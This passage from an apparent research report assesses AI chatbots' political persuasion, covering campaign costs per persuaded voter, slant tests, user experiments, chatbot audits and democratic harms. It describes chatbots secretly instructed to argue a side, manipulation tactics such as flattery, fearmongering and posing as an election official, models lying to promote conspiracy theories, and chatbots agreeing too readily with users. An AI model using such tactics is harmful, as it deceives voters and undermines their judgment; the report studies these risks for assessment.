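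More people also use chatbots now. Six leading services had an estimated 121 million daily users between them in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues write in 2026 that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week. This growth may make voters more willing to accept an invitation to talk with a political chatbot, but it doesn't give campaigns access to the conversations voters already have with ChatGPT or Claude. Repeating the Meta trials would show whether recruitment has become cheaper.

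Texting could change the result most, because a campaign that already has voters' phone numbers doesn't need to buy advertisements to find them. Each conversation costs the price of a text divided by the share of people who reply, plus the cost of inference. In an invented example, a text costs 3 cents, 2% of people reply, and inference costs 5 cents per conversation. Each conversation then costs $1.55, and with a lasting effect of 5 points, each persuaded voter costs $31. If only 1% reply, the cost is $61. Texts are also short, and limiting AI to the length and speed of human messages cut its effect by about 30% in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which would raise the $31 to about $44. An assessor needs real prices and reply rates from campaigns to replace the invented ones.

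### Threats the calculation does not fit

The calculation covers one open conversation between a voter and a campaign's chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media with AI-written posts may be more cost-effective. Checking this would require knowing the cost per real person who sees a post and the effect of seeing it. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though keeping people talking for months would cost a campaign far more than a single conversation.

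The calculation is least useful when the operator already has an audience. A company that secretly changes its own chatbot's instructions pays nothing to recruit users, and it would have paid for the computing anyway. Its cost per persuaded voter therefore looks close to zero, however few people it persuades. Hidden persuasion would be expensive for an outsider who had to buy such an audience. Velez and colleagues paid participants to keep using their chatbot, and its hidden arguments changed the hypothetical vote on basic income by only about one percentage point. At that rate, every dollar paid per participant adds about $100 to the cost of a changed vote.

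For the company itself, the main cost is the business it could lose. If hidden persuasion drives away one user in 200, and each user is worth $100 in profit, the company loses an average of 50 cents per user. If it also changes the position of one user in 100, each changed position costs $50, about as much as one bought through Prolific. These numbers are invented, but participants in the field experiment did become slightly less willing to keep using a chatbot that argued with them. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash from customers.

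## Testing chatbots' ordinary political answers for slant

When a voter asks an ordinary chatbot about a ballot measure, the answer can favour one side even if nobody intends it to. An assessor needs to know whether such answers are slanted and, if so, whether the slant changes what users think. Most published tests examine only whether the answers are slanted.

### Where a slant comes from

The text a model learns from in pre-training contains more of some views than others. Post-training can add to the slant, because developers reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three open models survey questions about policy before and after post-training. On their scale, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4. On the 2022 questions,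 post-training moved all three models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, leaving them close to the average strong Democrat.

A model with only pre-training hasn't been trained to answer questions, so its score near the centre may reflect arbitrary answers instead of balanced ones. Its answers mostly stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which suggests they weren't entirely random. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from human feedback.

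System prompts can change a chatbot's political lean within hours, as the Grok episode showed, and they can also reduce it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral.

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what it finds. In the Forum AI study of four chatbots, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* warns that disinformation can fill the gap where election officials don't publish good voting information online.

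### A lean without an opponent

The effects of rival campaigns partly cancel out, but a chatbot's slant may go unopposed. Suppose a million voters ask the same chatbot about a ballot measure, and its answers persuade one in 200 of them to switch to "yes". That adds 5,000 "yes" votes, and the "no" campaign has no reason to respond if it hasn't noticed the slant. Users may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with a campaign, although people who suspect a chatbot of bias are harder to persuade.

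Chatbots that lean in different directions could also cancel out each other's influence. Forum AI found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right. But they would cancel out fully only if the two groups had equal influence, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together have far more users than Grok.

### Political questionnaires

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot the questions pollsters ask people. Aldahoul and colleagues told 41 models to pretend to be American voters and answer 46 policy questions. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. When the researchers had models vote on congressional bills instead, most looked fairly moderate, falling between the two parties. How slanted a model looks therefore depends on the task and on whom researchers compare it with.

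Users rarely ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter and answer in one word. To test ordinary use, Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three more models judged the replies and rated 64% to 80% of those from each of the five as neutral. They rated more replies liberal than conservative for every model, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3.

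Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been one of the least liberal models on the questionnaire, but in these conversations it leaned further left than Grok or DeepSeek. A questionnaire score is therefore a poor guide to what users will read. A model with a small average lean can also be slanted on particular topics. Grok had the smallest net lean of the five models, but about a third of its replies took a side. It leaned right on military subjects and left on criminal justice. The ratings are uncertain because the three judges agreed only modestly. One judge, GPT-4o, was also among the most liberal models on the questionnaire, so its standard for a neutral reply may be skewed.

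### Paired prompts

Another kind of test checks whether a model treats requests from opposite sides equally. Suppose one prompt asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a $15 minimum wage, and a second asks for one against it. The model answers each separately, writing three detailed paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second. Another model, the grader, then compares the two replies.

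This pair of replies would score badly for even-handedness under the method in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), because they differ in depth and evidence. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges the other side and whether the model refused either request. If both essays had three equally detailed paragraphs, the pair would probably pass, even if readers found one essay much more convincing.

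Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the newer scores are not clear evidence of improvement.

These scores measure how often a model treats the two sides unequally, but not which side benefits. If 5% of pairs fail, the failures could all favour Democrats or be split evenly. Anthropic also weighted every topic equally, regardless of how often people ask about it. It tested only single replies, so the test would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

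Claude graded the replies, so the results call for caution. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The disagreements show a problem in defining even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs.

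OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays, while the charged conservative one declares that the country is being invaded. A grader looks for five faults:

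- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts pulled answers off balance more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 0.51% of responses concerned elections, as with American conversations with Claude in September 2026, up to 2% of election answers could be biased without contradicting the estimate. The test left out web search, which many election answers depend on. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to this evaluation but gives no newer scores.

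Developers have a commercial reason to look neutral, because a presidential order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI that sacrifices accuracy to ideology (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for its even-handedness test, so outsiders can at least repeat it.

### Experiments with users

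Only an experiment with people can show whether a chatbot's slant changes their opinions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions created the slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, asked the chatbot for feedback and then revised their budgets. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when the chatbot was slanted against the participant's party.

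| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the chatbot's direction, and four differed significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral version. In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began by asking what the subject was. Their opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's side, though not in every group. Noticing the bias did not make people less susceptible to it.

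Fisher and colleagues told the chatbot which side to take, so their results are better evidence about secret instructions than about an unintended lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested leading models without such instructions. They recruited 935 registered voters before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race. Most of them had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About a quarter of the undecided moved to Biden, and nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support.

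The models' replies favoured Biden. In a separate test, 18 models refused to describe the drawbacks of his policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's. But Potter and colleagues could not establish that this lean caused the shift. Accurate information about the candidates might have had a similar effect.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more direct test with newer models. They asked 1,523 Americans about four policy proposals, on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned each participant either to no conversation or to a three-minute one with a chatbot. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The researchers chose this second group because the models' questionnaire answers on the topic leaned liberal or conservative.

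The natural conversations moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's position, a shift indistinguishable from zero. Instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points. The paper also reports that chatbots moved people by 3.5 points on average, but that figure combines both kinds of conversation, and the instructed ones account for all of it.

This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary lean has little immediate effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one. The researchers report the margin of error as an odds ratio, which converts to about −1.8 to +1.4 percentage points at the rate implied by their other results, so a one-point shift remains possible. The main comparison, between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models, would also miss a slant all the models share. However, neither group of models moved people detectably when the researchers compared it with balanced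 conversations and no conversation.

Potter and colleagues may have reached a conflicting result because their participants discussed candidates instead of policy proposals, or because the models were older. Neither experiment studied people who consult the same chatbot for years.

### Even treatment can still move people

A model can score 100% for even-handedness and still change its users' opinions, because the test compares two replies and each user normally reads only one. If supporters and opponents of a tax each ask for the best case for their own view and get equally good replies, the two groups may move further apart.

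Balanced information can also move everyone in the same direction. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal on little-known policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used the guide rated it as unbiased but also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. These changes may be welcome, but they show that an assessor cannot infer the size of a chatbot's effect from its neutrality score.

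### Checks around the 2026 midterms

Most independent tests before the midterms checked whether chatbots got the facts about voting right. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. A model can be even-handed and still get these facts wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 96% for even-handedness but gave accurate and complete answers only 64% of the time.

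Even errors with no political content can help one side if they affect the other side's voters more. Across the six models, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones, so Spanish-speaking voters were more likely to get poor guidance.

In October, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The *Washington Post* tested 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots and found that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, according to Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026). When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, and a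 guide for the wrong district lists the wrong candidates. Overall, they named the right district only about 41% of the time.

Chatbots also recommended candidates. NPR tested five and, after some pushing, got lists of whom to vote for from four of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised voting for the incumbent mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. One recommendation cannot show a slant, because it may fit what the voter asked for. An auditor would need to invent many pairs of voters with opposite views, ask for advice on behalf of each voter, and check whether liberals and conservatives get equally suitable candidates. Voters with evenly mixed views would be especially informative, since a chatbot that recommends the same party to nearly all of them probably favors that party.

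### Auditing the same chatbot over time

An outsider who regularly asks a chatbot the same questions can detect changes in its answers without seeing its instructions. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an audit that happened to detect such a change. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI answers switched from written summaries to lists of links, and the change seemed more pronounced for election questions. Only the format changed in this case, but the same method could reveal a new political slant.

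An auditor needs more answers to detect a smaller change in slant. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers normally favour one party, and a new instruction raises this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 430 answers from before it and 430 from after it. If the share rose only to 6%, the auditor would need about 8,000 from each period. The audit also needs many different questions, because repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other. An auditor who tested every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year, and should confirm any alarm with fresh answers.

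Auditors need access to the product that voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues questioned five of their six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt and safeguards. Meta offered no such interface, so they typed the questions for its model by hand. They also asked each question only once, from accounts with no history. Such an audit could miss a secret instruction that applied only to users in one state, or to people whose past chats suggested they were undecided.

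Better access would include permission to run automated tests on the consumer app, using test accounts with realistic locations and histories. Developers would also need to tell auditors when they change a model or its system prompt, and keep the old version available for comparison. If answers change in the app but not in the same model without the app's instructions, the cause is probably the system prompt or web search. Records of the pages retrieved for each answer would help auditors tell which. Even then, auditors would need the company's internal records to find out who changed the answers and why.

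## Deciding when persuasion harms democracy

The size of a persuasive effect doesn't show whether it is harmful. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments. Most people would still object more to a company that used hidden arguments, because it would be deceiving its users. If the open conversation gave people accurate reasons they hadn't considered, its large effect might be welcome.

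Whether a chatbot's persuasion harms democracy depends on how it persuades, whether the effect could decide an election, and who controls the chatbot. It also depends on how the chatbot affects people's knowledge, their trust and how far apart their opinions are, and on whether AI is better or worse than the persuasion it replaces. These criteria can conflict. For example, a scrupulously honest chatbot that half the country consults would persuade by acceptable means, but would still give whoever controls it a worrying amount of influence.

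### Unfair means

Simon draws the line between persuasion and manipulation at whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, turned a similar idea into definitions that an assessor can apply to a transcript. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it meets three conditions:

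- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior.
- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to weaken the person's ability to make their own decision well.

These definitions don't require anyone to know what the chatbot or its operator intended. They also cover output that only strengthens an existing opinion, which an experiment that tests whether people change their minds could miss.

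El-Sayed and colleagues separate the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Manipulation is a harmful process because it undermines a person's judgment, even if the person ends up no worse off. Honest persuasion can also lead to harmful outcomes. For example, someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. The researchers focus on the process, partly because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is harmful. That is a strong reason in politics, where supporters of opposing candidates disagree about which result would be bad.

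The researchers list six mechanisms that can make AI persuasion harmful. The election examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | Contributing features | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Praising a voter's judgment before attacking a candidate |
| Anthropomorphism | Human name, simulated feelings | Claiming to be frightened by a candidate's plans |
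| Personalization | Remembering the user, adapting to views or personality | Choosing crime stories for a user who is known to be anxious |
| Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise | Posing as a retired election official |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, scapegoating, social pressure | Claiming that the voter's whole street has switched sides |
| Altering how choices appear | Anchoring, cherry-picking | Listing a tax plan's costs and none of its benefits |

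Some of these mechanisms are more harmful than others. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalization by itself, because giving people reasons that fit their own situation can be part of honest argument. Personalization becomes dangerous when it helps a chatbot find people who are susceptible to fearmongering.

An assessor can measure a chatbot's means of persuasion by counting false claims, checking whether the chatbot disclosed its aim, and having trained raters mark where any of the six mechanisms appear in transcripts. These checks can reveal an unfair method even if it persuaded nobody, but they don't show how much damage the method did.

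Counting false claims is most useful when the chatbot has no honest case to make. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. But telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

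This is probably consistent with the levers study, in which false claims added nothing to a chatbot's persuasive effect. The likely reason is that a chatbot arguing about an ordinary policy can use many true claims, so false ones add little, while a chatbot defending a false theory soon runs out of true claims.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach might cite sound evidence for exercise and also shame a client about their body. The same difficulty affects the most effective known method of AI persuasion, which is to make many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons it works: each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

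The first two explanations describe rational persuasion. The third describes a mental shortcut, which a chatbot could exploit even if every claim it made were true. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan similarly note in *Can AI persuade us?* that people treat fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise, even when the information is flawed. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right, so an assessor can't confidently say whether this method is fair.

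### Size compared with the election margin

An effect on votes can change who wins only if the election is close enough. The basic calculation is:

**change in a candidate's vote share = share of voters reached × effect among them**

If a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and raises support for a candidate among them by 1 percentage point, the candidate's total share rises by 0.1 points. In an election with five million voters, that is 5,000 votes. If those votes all come from the only other candidate, the gap between the two changes by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 points.

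Now suppose the other candidate's chatbot also reaches 10% of voters and has the same effect. The two efforts cancel:

**(0.10 × 1) − (0.10 × 1) = 0**

If the second chatbot reaches only 6% of voters, the first candidate keeps a net gain of 0.04 points, or 2,000 votes, so an assessor needs to estimate both sides' efforts. When the two chatbots' effects cancel out, the result is the same as it would have been without either, but if both chatbots lied, thousands of people still voted based on falsehoods.

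A change of 0.2 points in the gap will rarely decide an election. Suppose the gaps in competitive races follow a bell curve centred on a tie, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Without the chatbot, the candidate it supports would then lose by less than 0.2 points in about 1.6% of races. Someone who ran the same operation in 100 such races could expect to change one or two results, which might change who controls a legislature if control depended on a single seat.

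This criterion is flawed because it makes guilt depend on luck. The same deceptive campaign would count as harmless in a landslide and disastrous in a near-tie, and nobody knows the exact margin until the votes are counted. Bad weather or an ordinary advertisement could also decide a very close race without anyone having done wrong. The margin is more useful for choosing which contests to watch closely than for judging what a campaign or company did.

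### Unequal access and concentrated control

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways highly persuasive AI could concentrate power. It could strengthen those best able to afford and deploy it, such as large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments. It could also strengthen the companies that supply it, even if every campaign had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

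They also see a possible benefit for weaker groups. If persuasion of this quality becomes cheap, small charities and local activists could compete with richer rivals. A group that could never hire a champion debater can already use a chatbot that is more persuasive than one in a text conversation.

Such a group still lacks people's attention. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation without offering a reward. At that price, a group with $10,000 could hold about 2,700 conversations, while a rival with $1 million could hold about 270,000, a hundred times as many, using the same software. Cheap advocacy helps most when a group already has people to talk to, such as members, subscribers or website visitors, but too few staff to answer them.

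To measure unequal access, an assessor can test the chatbots that each side could realistically use and estimate how many conversations each side could afford. To measure a supplier's power, the assessor needs to run paired prompts like those in Anthropic's even-handedness test, run experiments on how much each model's arguments change people's views, and estimate how many voters use each model.

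Critics can reasonably reply that political influence was unequal long before chatbots. Rich donors buy advertisements, and newspaper owners choose their papers' editorial line. To show that AI makes this inequality worse, an assessor has to compare how unequal influence was before and after chatbots spread.

On present evidence, control by suppliers looks like the more serious concern. The levers study made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading company's chatbot, so rivals may be able to match the leading companies in persuasiveness. They would find it much harder to attract the hundreds of millions of people who already use the popular services. Argyle points out that letting the better argument win only works if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A dominant chatbot that argued well for some positions and declined to argue for others would not meet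 that condition, even if it never made a false claim.

### What people learn

The most hopeful view of AI persuasion is that it works by informing people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested part of this view in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They surveyed 2,499 people in the United Kingdom and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. The result held across the issues, models and prompting strategies they tested.

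In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the models' persuasiveness a good thing. He argues that they change the scale of conversation, which used to require a person on the other side, but that they are not superhuman persuaders. He also sees the experiments as consistent with other evidence that people adjust their views when they learn something new.

A quiz before and after a conversation is the obvious way to measure what a voter learns from a chatbot, but it should report knowledge of each side separately, because the total score can rise even when the voter learns only one side's facts. Suppose there are five important facts in favour of a ballot measure and five against it, and a voter knows two of each. A campaign's chatbot teaches the voter the other three in favour. The score rises from four to seven, but the voter now knows five reasons to vote "yes" and only two to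 vote "no". The quiz should also cover practical facts about voting, which chatbots often get wrong, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

Asking people whether they feel informed is a poor test of whether persuasion did harm. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants who heard an AI model's case for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than participants who heard the case against one. More reassuringly, later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while hearing the case for one did the posts little harm.

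### What AI displaces

Whether a chatbot leaves the public better off depends on what people would have heard without it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. A chatbot that makes some errors could still be better for the public than an attack advertisement.

Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to either a chatbot or whatever it is likely to replace, then comparing what they learn. Luettgau and colleagues did this with internet search. Researchers need to make the same comparison with campaign advertisements, partisan news and canvassers.

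Whether persuasion is judged harmful can depend on whether researchers measure the share of claims that are false or the number. In the debater experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the coached debaters made about five. Suppose that 10% of the AI's claims and 20% of the debaters' were false. The AI's error rate would be half the debaters', but its listener would hear nearly four false claims instead of one, along with about 33 true claims instead of four. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell what matters most, so the extra true claims may not help much.

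Comparing a chatbot with existing persuasion can excuse serious harm if the baseline is bad enough. A chatbot that deceives voters slightly less than the worst advertisements would pass this test, though few people would call it harmless. The chatbot may also add to existing persuasion instead of replacing it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. For someone who follows no news, the right comparison may be with hearing no argument at all.

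### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, wanted a standard that people with opposing politics could accept, so they chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens on some policies and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts, then take the survey again. People who disagree about the policies may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

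The researchers took the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed proposals from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. Conversations on the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of these participants said their views had changed.

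Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. Chance alone would rarely produce such a match (*p* = 0.02 for general political proposals and 0.01 for proposals about AI chatbots). People who talked about travel instead showed no similar pattern, so the match probably came from discussing the proposals. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

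The results on polarization were less encouraging. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, though that rise was not clearly larger than the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree too readily with their users, but they did not test this explanation.

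A smaller gap between the parties is not always an improvement, because a chatbot could close the gap by persuading everyone of the same false belief. Assessors should therefore consider changes in polarization alongside the measures of accuracy and knowledge.

DeliberationBench can detect a broad pattern of influence that runs against what people conclude after informed discussion. It is much less likely to detect a chatbot secretly instructed to sway people on a single issue, because one unusual result among 65 would barely affect the overall match between the chatbot's influence and that of deliberation. It also compares only where opinions end up, so a chatbot that lied to push people in the same direction as deliberation would pass.

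The choice of issues is a further limitation. About half of the proposals are about AI chatbots themselves, and none is about a candidate. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They acknowledge that experts still have to choose the briefing material, and that a chatbot could sometimes improve on deliberation by supplying a fact the citizens never heard. They therefore recommend examining any large divergence from the polls individually, and don't propose training models to match the polls.

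### Seven ways institutions could fail

Some harms would not appear in any single conversation. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues from EuroSafeAI and other research groups, treats democratic government as a loop in which citizens send demands and information to institutions, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond. The draft describes seven ways AI could weaken this loop. The measures in the table's last column are illustrations and don't come from the draft.

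| Failure | What goes wrong | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on similar models, and public debate contains fewer ways of seeing a problem | Variety of arguments in letters and speeches |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots agree with their users and harden their views | Willingness to revise opinions after months of use |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals overwhelm officials | Waiting times |
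| Epistemic flood | Plausible content spreads faster than anyone can check it | Time until a correction reaches the same audience |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Share of decisions an auditor can explain |
| Normative centralization | Governments adopt values that developers built into their models | How often buyers change the defaults |
| Power concentration | AI replaces citizens' work and cooperation, so leaders need citizens less | Share of public revenue that comes from taxes on work |

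Congested bureaucracy and unauditable authority have little to do with persuasion. The other failures overlap with it, but they can happen without a chatbot changing anyone's vote. In January 2024, for example, automated calls with a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire, telling them to "save their vote" for November. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even accurate content can create this kind of burden if enough of it arrives at once.

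The argument about concentrated power also covers a danger that an assessment of persuasion would miss. Governments have historically had to listen to citizens because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. States funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar effect by doing work that governments now need people for.

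The list is more useful for identifying where to look for harm than for showing that harm has occurred. One of its main examples of an overwhelmed bureaucracy is Maricopa County in Arizona, where activists flooded election offices with records requests after the 2020 election without needing advanced AI. The evidence on belief reinforcement is also weaker than the draft suggests. For example, the draft cites the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive, but that result also reflects GPT-4's advantage over a human.

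Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that earlier fears of online "filter bubbles" were overstated, but they think chatbots differ because they hold conversations, adapt to each user and increasingly remember past exchanges. They also acknowledge that a chatbot that understands someone's values could explain an opposing argument in terms that person finds convincing. Whether chatbots keep people from opposing views or help people understand them depends on how companies design the chatbots, and only studies of long-term users can show which they do.

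### Trust in institutions

Simon thinks AI threatens democracy more by eroding trust than by changing votes. Governments, political parties and news organizations are adopting AI, and people in many countries expect it to make these institutions worse. If people believe that politicians are using AI to interfere with elections, they may stop seeing elections as fair even if there is little interference. He considers AI's persuasive power a minor problem compared with elected leaders who violate the rule of law with impunity.

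Ordinary persuasion experiments can't measure this kind of damage, because the control group reads the same alarming news as everyone else. Researchers could instead survey people repeatedly about whether they trust the news and think votes are counted fairly. To find out how much AI contributes, they could show randomly chosen participants a report of AI interference and compare their answers with those of people who read about something else.

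Falling trust is not always harmful. If a government uses AI carelessly, or a company secretly slants its chatbot, people are right to trust it less. An assessor should therefore check whether people's trust in an institution matches its reliability. A decline in trust is worrying if it affects honest and dishonest institutions alike.

Simon's argument also applies to people who warn the public about AI persuasion. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested made people harder to persuade without significantly reducing their trust in AI. But a claim that chatbots are deciding elections, if it is based on a misread effect size, could convince people that their votes don't count even though chatbots have had little effect on how people vote.

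## Thresholds used by developers and regulators

For an assessment to lead to a decision, someone must set in advance a threshold for what is too dangerous, a test of whether a model has reached it, and an action to take if it has. OpenAI has all three for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model at this level needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded from its tests that the model Astra had reached this level and needed stronger safeguards.

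The schemes for persuasion are mostly less complete. The table compares the main ones, including three sets of European rules.

| Scheme | Threshold | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | Grades of persuasive ability, from low to critical | Mainly ratings of persuasiveness | No release above "medium" |
| OpenAI, since May 2026 | None set for manipulation | Monitoring after release | Investigating misuse |
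| Google DeepMind | Ability to change beliefs and behavior substantially, with severe harm | Experiments on people | Review of safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | No score announced | Simulated misuse | Improvements "as needed" |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Persuasion succeeds over 60% of the time | Conversations with people and with models | Safety review and restricted use |
| Karnofsky's 2024 proposal | Dramatic rise in the cost-effectiveness of persuasion | Views or votes changed per dollar | Strong safeguards |
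| EU AI Act: banned practices | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Case by case | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act: election systems | Intended to influence votes | The system's purpose | Risk management and human oversight |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platform or search engine | Yearly risk assessment | Measures to reduce the risk |

### Why OpenAI dropped its persuasion category

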